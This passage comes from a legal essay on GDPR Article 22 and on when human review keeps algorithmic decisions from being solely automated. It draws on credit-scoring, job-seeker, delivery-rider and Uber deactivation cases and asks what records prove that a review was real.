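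Bank B's position isn't entirely safe, because the Court set no percentage. "Almost all cases" described the facts, and the Court never held that a lower rate would be too low. If bank B refused only 50 of 1,000 applicants with scores above the cut-off, a court might still find that the bank drew strongly on the score.

Bank A's 970 refusals don't prove that nobody reviewed the files. Its underwriters may have studied every application and found that nearly all of these people couldn't afford the loan. A low score and an unaffordable loan often have the same causes, such as existing debts. The 30 approvals don't prove that anyone reviewed the files either, since an automatic rule could have approved customers with savings at the bank. It would be more useful to know how many of the 970 the bank would have accepted with better scores but otherwise identical files. The table gives three possible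 versions of bank A, all with 970 refusals.

| What happens at bank A | Refusals that a better score would have changed | Is the agency's score a decision? | Is the bank's refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters study each file and would refuse nearly all of these applicants anyway | 20 | Probably not | No |
| Underwriters study each file, usually defer to the score, and approve 30 people for reasons of their own | 900 | Probably | Probably not |
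| Nobody reads the files, and an automatic rule approves 30 people with savings | 900 | Probably | Yes |

In the middle version, the underwriters make a small but real contribution, which probably takes the bank's refusals outside Article 22 on the Article 29 Working Party's test. Article 22 still applies to the agency, because its score settles most cases. The legislature had dropped the words "or predominantly" from Article 22, but the Court's phrase "draws strongly" has brought back something close to them for scores that one company sells to another.

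### The same score for different buyers

The example also illustrates the main criticism from Genicot, who welcomed the judgment but thought it would be difficult to apply. If the same woman applies to both banks with the same score, the agency has made a decision about her at bank A but not at bank B. The GDPR's information duties require the agency to know in advance whether it is making an automated decision, yet nobody can foresee every use of a score, since employers and insurers use credit scores too.

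He suggested treating every credit agency score as a decision, and pointed to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible inspiration. Under that law, consumer reporting agencies must disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone later uses the score.

One answer is that this variation follows from the text of Article 22, which applies only to decisions with serious effects. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reads the judgment as saying that whether a score has such an effect depends mainly on how much weight lenders give it. That is coherent, just as the same exam mark can keep a student out of one university and make no difference at another. But this defense of the Court's logic doesn't help an agency that has to decide today what to tell people.

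An agency could reduce the uncertainty by asking customers in its contracts how they use its scores. It could also assume that a customer relies strongly on the scores unless the customer shows otherwise. Neither approach would be perfect, since a bank may change its practice or describe it too favourably, but the agency is better placed to ask than the applicant is.

Genicot's own solution also has a drawback, because classing a score as a decision triggers the prohibition in Article 22 as well as the duty to explain, which other articles of the GDPR impose. If every score were a decision, the agency would need an exception to the prohibition even for scores that bank B's underwriters treat as one factor among several. The American law avoids this problem because the disclosure duty Genicot describes doesn't depend on classing the score as a prohibited decision. A European legislature could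 likewise require an explanation of every score without extending the prohibition to all of them.

### What German courts made of "draws strongly"

The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The only provision that might have done so was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allowed companies to use scores under certain conditions, such as the use of a scientifically recognised statistical method to calculate them. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about section 31 because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. If it was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically breach Article 22(1). According to MediaLaws, the national court also had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ.

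That second point became central to a dispute before Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof). Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 to explain their scores. SCHUFA sent them tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities and referred them to its website for more. In 2025 the higher regional court in Dresden ordered it to disclose more, including how it weighted the most important criteria. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside and sent the cases back. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* explains that the Dresden judges had not established whether any of the scores had decisively influenced a company's decision about a contract.

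Claimants must in principle prove that influence, but the Federal Court of Justice made this much easier. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Several other higher regional courts had required more proof. SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption (*Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, 2026).

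The claimant still has to prove the facts that trigger the presumption, so *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) goes too far in describing this as a reversal of the burden of proof. But Hubrig, a Berlin lawyer, is right about the problem the presumption solves. Under the CJEU's judgment alone, a rejected applicant might have needed to know how the bank's employees used her score, which she can't see from outside.

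The presumption helps applicants at both banks. If bank B refuses a woman a few days after receiving her score, she can rely on the presumption even though bank B checks income and collateral. SCHUFA would then want to show that an underwriter refused her because the collateral was worthless. SCHUFA's defence would thus depend partly on real human review at the bank, although SCHUFA may know little more about the bank's procedures than the applicant does.

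Someone who is merely curious about her score, and whom no company has turned down, can't rely on the rulings to get an explanation. Hubrig objects that this reduces the right of access to a tool for limiting damage after the event. She expects insurers, online shops that screen for fraud and companies that screen tenants to use the same argument. Her criticism has force, but the restriction comes from the CJEU's own condition that the score must play a determining role, which is hard to say of a score that hasn't yet influenced anyone's decision.

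A new scoring provision in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which takes effect on 20 November 2026, may change this. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the provision requires SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage. Hubrig thinks the duty still applies only when the score is decisive. Reuters leaves open whether the new law will lead to further litigation. If Reuters' reading is correct, Germany will have separated the duty to explain a score from the question of whether the score is a decision, much as American law does.

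### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austrian courts had to apply the SCHUFA judgment to a single organisation, the public employment service (AMS). The AMS had developed a system called AMAS, which used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health impairments, care duties and previous career, to calculate the probability that a job seeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the group determined which support measures and funding a person could get.

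AMAS did not account for motivation, addiction, debts or housing. Advisers were supposed to discuss the result with the job seeker, treat it as a starting point and make the final assessment themselves. If the job seeker disagreed with the adviser's view of her prospects, the adviser had to record the disagreement.

The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but thought they didn't bind the AMS and that nobody could check compliance with them. It also argued that advisers had less time for each consultation and might routinely adopt the calculated value.

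The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions without any human intervention, and that the guidelines and training left the decision with the advisers. It treated whether advisers actually followed the guidelines as a separate matter that did not affect the system's lawfulness. The court came close to accepting the AMS's description of its own process as proof of human involvement.

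Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It held that calculating the value could itself be an automated decision if the value decisively determined a job seeker's group and significantly affected her. The advisers' final say did not rule this out, because the lender in SCHUFA also had the final say. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but AMAS could still be decisive.

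The Supreme Administrative Court did not decide whether AMAS was decisive. It sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings on which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them. Some reports missed this, including IOE's *Austria*, a news item from an employers' organisation, which stated that the court had confirmed that the algorithm was automated decision-making.

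Applying the SCHUFA reasoning inside one organisation was a bigger step than the Supreme Administrative Court made it seem. The CJEU's worry about circumvention was based on a situation with "three stakeholders", the applicant, the agency and the bank, and arose partly because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't produced. The AMS had developed its own system and could presumably explain it. But a single organisation can divide a process between software and staff however it likes, so it may find circumvention easier than two independent companies. The Supreme Administrative Court seems to have had this in mind when it warned that the separation between the calculation and the later decision might be purely formal.

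If its approach is right, the bank's own software in the original loan example would also make the decision whenever the clerk relied on it decisively, even if he had some real influence on a few cases. He would need to do more than the Working Party's guidelines appear to require. The CJEU hasn't said whether its reasoning extends that far.

The Federal Administrative Court reconsidered the case and ruled for the AMS again. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) dates the ruling to 1 September 2025. This time the court looked more closely at the advisers' work. According to PPC Land, it found that advisers were trained to assess job prospects independently, always interviewed the job seeker first and were explicitly allowed to correct the calculated value.

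These findings are much better evidence than a mere statement that a human decides. An adviser who has interviewed someone knows about that person's motivation, debts and housing, which AMAS did not consider. But advisers who are allowed to correct a value do not necessarily do so. Staff at the Polish employment offices were also allowed to, but rarely did.

VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all the data connected with AMAS before the ruling, and that the project is over for good.

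## At which stage the human must act

The Austrian advisers met every job seeker, so the courts only had to ask how much their judgement counted. In many other organisations, staff only design the system, read files that software has already selected, spot-check a few results or answer complaints. Even if they do this work skilfully and carefully, the organisation may still make thousands of solely automated decisions, because its staff act at the wrong stage or on the wrong cases.

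### The applicants nobody reads

Suppose a company receives 5,000 job applications. Software scores them, sends 4,800 rejections overnight and passes the other 200 files to a recruiter. She knows the jobs, has full authority to invite or reject applicants, and spends half an hour on each file. She invites 40 people and rejects 160.

She decided those 160 rejections but not the software's 4,800, because she never saw those files and may not even know who applied. If the software is wrong about 2 percent of the people it rejects, it has turned away 96 good candidates. If she spent an hour on each of her 200 files instead of half an hour, she might choose better among them, but the software would still reject the 96.

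No human was involved in the results of 96 percent of the applicants, and the recruiter made only about 3 percent of the 4,960 rejections, even though the company could truthfully claim that a human approved every invitation. Article 22 protects each person against a decision about that person, so the company can't count the recruiter's review of some applicants as human involvement for the rest. The rejections are also serious enough for Article 22 to apply, since recital 71 gives online recruitment as an example. The company may have an exception, as the Working Party accepted for very large numbers of applications, but it must then provide the safeguards to all 4,800 applicants rejected without human involvement.

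If the software only ranks applicants, the rejection of someone whose file the recruiter never opens is probably still solely automated. Suppose the software ranks all 5,000 applicants and rejects nobody, and the recruiter reads down the list until number 200, when she has enough candidates. The applicant at number 3,000 is still rejected, a little later. She was free to open his file but didn't, so his result depended on his rank and on where she stopped. She may have noticed that the files were getting worse and concluded that the rest weren't worth reading, but then she was judging the ranking without assessing him.

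Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna recount that in the French university admissions case, one algorithm ranked applicants by where they lived, the order of their preferences and their family situation, and another made offers from that ranking. If too many applicants met the same criteria, the software chose among them at random. University staff couldn't influence any offer, so the French authority didn't have to decide what difference a human reading the ranked list would have made.

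### Setting the rules beforehand

Controllers sometimes point to the people who configured the software as evidence of human involvement. Foodinho, a subsidiary of GlovoApp23, the Spanish company behind the Glovo delivery app, did this in Italy. It had 18,684 registered riders when inspectors visited in 2019. Riders booked one-hour slots through an app, and those with a higher "excellence score" saw the free slots earlier, which left fewer for the others.

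The score ran from 0 to 100 and covered a rider's last 50 deliveries. According to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), the Italian data protection authority's order against the company, it had five components:

- work during busy hours (35 percent)
- efficiency, such as accepting an order within 30 seconds (35 percent)
- customer feedback (15 percent)
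- completed orders (10 percent)
- feedback from restaurants and shops (5 percent)

Foodinho argued that the score wasn't solely automated, because staff at its parent company had set the parameters and its own staff adapted them to local needs. Garante Privacy rejected this, reasoning that every such algorithm needs parameters and that setting them doesn't in itself stop the resulting decisions from being solely automated. The order doesn't argue the point at length, but it is surely right, because whoever chose 35 percent for busy hours was deciding about riders in general and knew nothing about the rider who missed a Saturday evening because he was ill.

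Foodinho also said its staff could correct a score by hand, for instance if a rider complained about a bad rating. The authority replied that this correction affected only one of the many pieces of data in the system. Feedback made up 20 percent of the score, so correcting it left the other 80 percent unchanged. The company kept some slots open to everyone regardless of score, but it didn't specify how many, and the authority thought these slots made no substantial difference.

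The authority accepted that Foodinho could rely on the exception for contracts, but found that it had breached Article 22(3) by not providing the safeguards that come with the exception. The heading of Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's case summary, which says that Article 22 prohibits this kind of scoring, therefore goes too far.

Six weeks later the authority ruled on a simpler system. Deliveroo had about 8,000 riders in Italy, who booked their shifts every Monday. According to the company's explanation, recorded in Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021), riders could start booking at 11, 3 or 5 o'clock, depending on whether they made themselves available on weekend evenings and whether they turned up for the shifts they had booked. Nardocci (2021) notes that in both cases the authority criticised the automated booking of shifts and found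 a breach of Article 22(3). It fined Deliveroo 2.5 million euros for this and other violations, according to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection supervisory authority fines two food delivery companies* (2021).

In 2019, the Finnish Data Protection Ombudsman considered an even simpler rule, an age threshold that the lender Svea Ekonomi used to exclude credit applicants automatically. Mike reports that the Ombudsman applied Article 22(1) and ordered the company to inform people about the logic of the decision, its role in the assessment and its consequences.

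Svea Ekonomi is probably the best case for treating the rule-maker as the decision-maker, because the manager who picks an age limit knows exactly whom it will exclude, which nobody can predict with a complex model. The Ombudsman objected that age alone doesn't describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay, but that is mainly a reason to think the rule was bad. The decisions were solely automated because nobody considered anything else about the people the limit excluded, and that reason would apply to a good rule as well.

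### Reviewing only some outcomes

A lender might let software approve loans and have staff review every application the software would refuse. The European Commission described something like this in the 1990s, and it puts human review where a mistake is likely to hurt the applicant most. But the approvals are still solely automated decisions. Article 22(1) isn't limited to unfavourable decisions, and a loan contract changes the borrower's rights and duties, so the lender needs an exception to automate approvals. Few borrowers will complain about being approved, though one who borrowed more than she could repay might.

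The recruiter's company does the opposite and has her read the files the software already favours. In the same 100 hours she could have looked at all 4,800 rejected files, but for only 75 seconds each, and she might well have confirmed the software's rejections without really assessing them. Or she could have spent half an hour on each of the 200 rejected applicants closest to the cut-off, which would have left the other 4,600 without a human decision.

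The District Court of The Hague accepted a process in which a human considered the people whom the software had marked down. Applicants for a gun licence fill in an electronic questionnaire, and a program weighs their answers. As Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe the case, the police chief then decides using the program's result, a background check and the applicant's own statements. A negative result leads to a refusal unless something clearly casts doubt on it. The program therefore strongly influences the decisions, but the court held that they weren't solely automated. Unlike the 4,800 job applicants, each person with a negative result still has their case considered by a human, who can depart from the result if there is reason to.

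Sampling is another way to review only some cases. Suppose a second recruiter reads a random 240 of the 4,800 files before the rejections go out, and can put candidates back under consideration. Those 240 cases have had human involvement. On average, she will find about five of the 96 good candidates, and the other 91 will still be rejected.

The 4,560 people whose files she didn't open got no human review, even though the company might say that every applicant had a one-in-twenty chance of it. Mike cites another scholar, Sarra, for the view that a person must have intervened specifically and materially in the individual decision, and that general monitoring isn't enough. The point about monitoring seems right, because checking how well a system works overall is a different task from deciding someone's case.

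Sampling would still let the company estimate, from the five mistakes in 240 files, how often its software goes wrong. If all five candidates had foreign degrees, the recruiter could read every rejected file with a foreign degree, and those applicants would also get a human decision. In the Foodinho case, Garante Privacy criticised the company for having no measures to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Such checks are safeguards for lawful automated decisions, but they don't take the unsampled cases outside Article 22.

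### Correcting after a complaint

Foodinho told the authority that riders could reach a human through a chat, an email address and help desks. Even a good complaints service can't change whether a decision was solely automated, because people complain afterwards. If human intervention under Article 22(3) meant that a decision was no longer solely automated, Article 22 would no longer apply to any controller that provided the safeguard it requires.

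There are practical reasons too. By the time an employee answers, the rider may have lost the slot to someone else, and many people never complain. The authority found no evidence that Foodinho had set up its channels for challenging automated decisions, or that riders knew they could challenge them.

After inspections between December 2022 and July 2023, Garante Privacy (2024) issued a second decision against Foodinho. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the company still had not given riders a way to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. The authority ordered it to have adequately trained operators verify the algorithm's decisions, and to reword the messages it sent to riders whose accounts it blocked or deactivated. The operators' work could count as human involvement if they check a block before it takes effect and can stop it, but if they check it only afterwards, the rider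 has already been subject to a solely automated decision.

A controller could also announce a provisional decision before making the final one. Suppose the company sends its 4,800 applicants a provisional rejection and gives them two weeks to respond. If a recruiter properly reconsiders everyone who responds, those applicants get a human decision. For the rest, the rejection becomes final without anyone having looked at it.

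### Locating the decision

In most of these examples, the software acts last or nobody looks at the person's case afterwards. Article 22 is harder to apply when a human really does consider the person's case after an automated step. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that in every case they studied, up to April 2022, courts and regulators looked at the last stage of the process to decide whether it was solely automated.

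In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) explained that the last stage can be the wrong place to look for human involvement, because an earlier automated step may already have settled the result. They used simplified examples based on real systems to examine what they call multi-stage profiling, and identified five complications. One is selective automation, in which software alone decides for some people although the process generally has enough human input, as at the recruiter's company. Another is that it may be unclear which step is the decision. They also asked, as Mike recounts, whether to judge significance by each individual outcome or by the cumulative effect. Davis and Schwemer quote Binns and Veale's remark that there seemed to be "no easy answers" in case law or regulatory guidance.

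Davis and Schwemer discuss the problem of "locating decisions", a term they credit to Binns and Veale. They would read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include a recommendation or other measure that leads to a particular result for someone. On that reading, a process can contain several decisions, and one of them may be solely automated even though a human makes the final one. Their example is a program that finds similar earlier cases for an official who must decide on a welfare benefit. On the usual view, the official's decision is the only one, and Article 22 doesn't apply if she makes it properly. Davis and Schwemer think this view wrongly assumes that the relevant decision is always the final one.

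They anticipate the objection that this makes the word "solely" redundant. They reply that the official's own decision stays outside Article 22 because a human contributed to it, while the program's earlier decision may fall within the article. This is coherent, and a few months later the Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores that one organisation passes to another.

Davis and Schwemer are less convincing when they turn to the Working Party's demand that human involvement be meaningful. They see no basis for it in Article 22, and believe that a broad reading of "decision" makes the test unnecessary. A regulator would only have to ask how strongly the automated step affected the person, and the effect would be stronger the less the human contributed. But to find out how much the program's selection of cases affected a benefit claimant, the regulator must find out what the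 official did with that selection, including whether she read other cases and whether she ever departed from the pattern. A regulator applying the test of meaningful involvement would ask much the same questions.

### How much sorting the article covers

A broad reading of "decision" could make Article 22 unmanageable. If every output that contributes to a result is a decision, the article might cover software that deletes duplicate applications, sorts applications by region or lists those with early deadlines first. The company would need an exception for each step and would have to explain every step to every applicant.

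Davis and Schwemer rely on the condition of a legal or similarly significant effect to prevent this, and regard it as the key question for anyone who uses such tools. The condition is easy to apply in clear cases. An automatic rejection meets it because it ends the application, while deleting a duplicate does not change the applicant's position.

The cases in between are difficult. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe rulings in which the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber did not affect drivers significantly enough when it matched them with passengers or temporarily blocked them after a fraud signal. The drivers hadn't shown that the matching had more than trivial consequences. The same court held that the ride-hailing company Ola did significantly affect its drivers when it automatically imposed fines or deductions from their fares. These were first-instance rulings, and the appeal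 court was stricter with Uber in 2023, so they illustrate the distinction but don't settle it.

Mike generalises from cases like these that not being selected in a single transaction doesn't reach the threshold, but being flagged, moved down a ranking or penalised by an algorithm does if it changes someone's standing and their access to later opportunities. This explains Foodinho rather well, since a rider who misses one order loses only a few euros, while a low score affects his access to shifts the following week.

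Job applications fit the distinction less well. Each of the 4,800 missed out on one job, and their standing with other employers is unchanged, yet automated recruitment is a typical case for Article 22. What someone could lose in a single transaction must therefore matter too. Mike also argues that automated steps that are minor individually can have a significant effect together. A driver loses little if the software passes him over once, but he could lose much of his income if this happens every day.

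The effect of a sorting step can also depend on what the organisation does next. Suppose the software rejects nobody but puts 4,800 applications in a folder marked "read later". If the recruiter regularly reads them while jobs are still open, the software has only delayed them, but if the jobs have always been filled by then, it has in effect rejected 4,800 people.

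## How a controller proves that the review was real

A controller's description of its review procedure is weak evidence if someone disputes it and the controller has nothing else to offer. Uber told the Dutch courts that employees, not just software, decided which drivers to remove from its app for fraud. An Amsterdam district court accepted this in March 2021. Two years later, the appeal court considered the same deactivations, heard much the same description of the same team, and rejected it for three of the four drivers.

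### From fraud signal to closed account

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) started its legal challenge in October 2020. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the union represented three UK drivers, while the International Alliance of App-based Transport Workers represented a fourth from Lisbon. Uber had told each driver in a message that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the appeal ruling.

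Uber said that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information to confirm or rule out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver.

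On paper, Uber's review process is far better than the bank clerk's "confirm" button. Two people look at the case, either can block the result, and both must consider more than the software's output. If Uber's staff really worked this way, hardly anyone would call their involvement token.

The district court never established whether Uber's risk team had really reviewed the decisions, because the drivers had not contested Uber's account of the team. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, explain that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it. The court therefore concluded that the decisions weren't solely automated, and refused to order Uber to explain its algorithm. Gellert and his co-authors thought the case clear-cut, since a whole team had taken the decisions. They were right on the uncontested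 facts, but Uber's account of those facts turned out to be weak.

The same court reached the opposite result in another case, also without testing the evidence. It ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver on the ground that Uber had removed them by solely automated decisions. According to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*, Uber replied that it hadn't known about the case and that the court had given a default judgment. Nobody contested Uber's account in the first case or the drivers' account in the second, so neither judgment is evidence of what Uber's reviewers did.

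The groups supporting the drivers considered an appeal. Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands* reports that they were concerned the March rulings put an undue burden of proof on workers.

### What Uber couldn't show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023. In the deactivation case (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796), it held that Uber had infringed Article 22 by removing three of the four drivers through solely automated decisions. Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, notes that the ruling overturned the lower court's finding on the "humans in the loop".

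Uber claimed that one or more people from its Risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case after a fraud signal. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court ruled that Uber had not shown that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team had talked to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and had then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

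Those examples would have helped Uber even though they concerned other drivers. Suppose Uber had shown that the team spoke to 200 of 500 blocked drivers and gave 60 of them their accounts back. The court would have known that the team did not simply confirm every fraud signal. It still wouldn't have known whether anyone had properly considered these three drivers' cases, so Uber would also have needed evidence from the three drivers' files.

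The fourth driver lost. Uber stated that it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it. The court thought this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. That was a fairly low standard, because staff can hold an interview as a formality after they have made up their minds. But the interview was a specific event in the driver's own case, and the driver could have denied it if it hadn't happened.

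The appeal court found that Uber had not shown its review to be more than a symbolic act. The union ADCU slightly overstates this in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, saying the court found that the review was nothing more than symbolic. The three drivers won either way, but another company with an identical procedure and better records might win.

The parallel rulings add less about reviewers. One concerned Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares, and the other Ola's fraud probability scores, earnings profiles and allocation of trips. In both, the parties mainly disputed whether these systems affected drivers significantly and what the companies had to disclose. The appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests for information, more than the district court had.

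Uber then had to explain the deactivations to the three successful drivers, and in October 2023 the district court considered whether it had. *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds*, a TechCrunch report from that month, describes how Uber answered the drivers very differently, giving two of them no information about the automated flags that triggered the reviews. According to the ADCU, Uber had sent only more details of the human review, which the appeal court had already discounted, and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The court refused to reopen that question. By then the penalties, at €4,000 a day, had reached €584,000.

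Uber responded publicly that specially trained staff had reviewed the accounts and that the court had confirmed this. That may be true, but the appeal court did not think having a human team was enough and wanted to know what difference the team had made.

### Who has to prove what

Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure generally requires the party that relies on a fact to prove it. Applied simply, this rule would have required the drivers to prove that nobody in a Kraków office they had never seen had properly reviewed their cases. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023), the website of a Leiden law professor, raise the question of whether the appeal court partly reversed the burden of proof in the parallel Uber case.

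The court may not have needed to reverse the burden of proof. A court can leave the burden where it is and still expect a party to give details that only it has. The drivers said that there had been no meaningful involvement, and Uber's denial was not detailed enough to count as a proper answer. The outcome is similar to a reversal, but Uber would have had to do less to avoid it than if the burden had been reversed. A few well-documented cases might have forced the drivers to bring their own evidence.

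The GDPR also supports asking the controller for proof. Under Article 5(2), the accountability principle, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles, including lawfulness and fairness. Article 24 extends this duty to the regulation as a whole. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), a case about hackers who stole data from the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a controller facing a claim for damages must prove that its security measures were appropriate.

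In the Bulgarian case, the tax agency had to prove that its security was adequate. A platform should arguably have to prove that its reviews were real for the same reason, which is that the organisation holds the evidence and the individual can see only the result. This is an inference, because the case concerned security rather than human involvement. The data subject would still have to show that there was a decision, that it affected her seriously, and that there is some reason to think software produced it. The controller would then have to show what its reviewer contributed.

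A data protection authority is in a stronger position than a driver because it can demand documents even if nobody contests the company's account. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator, which had received the original complaint, describes them as temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that there was no human intervention at all. It also found that temporary blocks significantly affected drivers, although the Amsterdam District Court had thought otherwise in 2021.

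Uber disputes part of this and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that low ratings had led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021 (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If someone reviewed those 126 drivers, the files should show it, and a judge could read all of them. The authority had not released its full decision when the compliance vendor Kaamel analysed the case in *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), so it remains unclear what records Uber produced.

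Proof will matter even more under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026. Kaamel notes that Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. A platform could no longer defend an automatic deactivation by citing an exception in GDPR Article 22. It would have to show that a person made the decision, and a signature from Kraków would presumably still not be convincing proof.

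### What the person concerned can find out

A driver who suspects that the human review was only a formality needs information to challenge it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people request "meaningful information" about automated decisions from controllers. But the appeal court held that this right applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The driver therefore has to prove that the review was a formality before she can get the explanation that might help her do so.

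Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this narrow reading. The provision requires an explanation "at least in those cases", and he argues that the phrase can refer to automated decision-making generally. The Austrian data protection authority granted a request in 2020 although the decision wasn't solely automated. He also points out that people have an interest in an explanation when an algorithm played a crucial part in a decision a human finally made. That seems right, but he admits that the provision is badly drafted and the court's reading is understandable.

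When the right does apply, the appeal court wanted the company to disclose the factors it considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Trade secrets could not justify withholding everything. Uber eventually met this standard for one driver by explaining that an automated rule had flagged him because the number of cancelled rides for which he collected a fee was disproportionately high compared with the number of rides he completed. He also wanted to know the exact ratio that triggered a flag, but the judge agreed with Uber that publishing it would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below the limit.

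The Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, suggested that she couldn't afford it. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

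If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't automatically exclude such information from access. Uber's ratio would be a good test. A driver could learn most from being told how many fewer cancellations would have kept him off the list, but a fraudster would want the same number. Under the 2025 judgment, Uber might still withhold the number from the driver, but it would have to give it to the authority or court.

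This helps with the question of human involvement only indirectly, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns automated decisions within Article 22. It entitles people to learn what the software did with their data, but not what a reviewer did. Still, a driver who knows that cancellations triggered the flag can ask whether anyone checked why he cancelled. If he cancelled a dozen trips because the police had closed a road, and Uber's answer doesn't mention the closure, he has a concrete reason to doubt the review.

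He may also be able to find out whether anyone opened his file. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held in June 2023 that people can obtain the dates and purposes of consultations of their personal data, though usually not the names of the employees. This falls under the general right of access, so he doesn't first have to prove that the decision was solely automated. A company would find it hard to explain a log with no consultation between the fraud signal and the deactivation, and nearly as hard to explain one with a consultation of eight seconds, though the judgment doesn't expressly entitle people to know the duration.

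### What different records can prove

Dastra, another vendor, suggests that controllers keep logs of interventions, figures for the share of decisions staff actually reviewed, and examples of automated decisions they overturned. Kaamel wants records from which an outsider can reconstruct the software's output, the human's judgement and the final result. Neither list is legally binding, but the records on either one would have answered some of the appeal court's questions.

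Instructions to staff are the easiest evidence to produce and among the weakest. They show what the employer wanted reviewers to do, but it may have written them for appearance. Uber instructed employees in its protocols to look at other facts, and the court was still unsure whether they had. Instructions are much stronger evidence against a controller. If a manual requires reviewers to confirm every fraud signal above a certain score, it is hard to argue that the review was real.

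Review time can likewise disprove real involvement but can't prove it. A reviewer who closes 40 accounts in ten minutes, spending 15 seconds on each, cannot have investigated any of them. If a file stayed open for 20 minutes, the reviewer may have read it carefully or may have been away from her desk. Average times are even weaker evidence because they can hide very short reviews. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of nine files and 48.5 minutes on the tenth averages five minutes per file, even though she barely looked at nine of them.

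Case notes are more useful if they contain details that could only have come from examining the case. "Fraud confirmed after manual review" could describe any driver. A more useful note would say that the driver cancelled 14 trips, that a road closure explained 11 of them, and that the other three were too few to prove fraud. The date also matters, because a note written on the day of the decision is better evidence than one written after the driver's lawyer called.

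Contact with the person affected creates evidence that doesn't come only from the controller. A driver, for example, can also say whether an interview took place and what the two sides discussed. But a decision can be real without contact, since a good underwriter can refuse a loan on the documents alone. BDK Advokati reads the Uber ruling as requiring controllers to give people a real opportunity to state their view before deciding. That reading is too broad if it covers every decision with human involvement, because Article 22(3) applies only to permitted automated decisions. The court treated the lack of contact as evidence that the review was token, and strong case notes might have made up for it.

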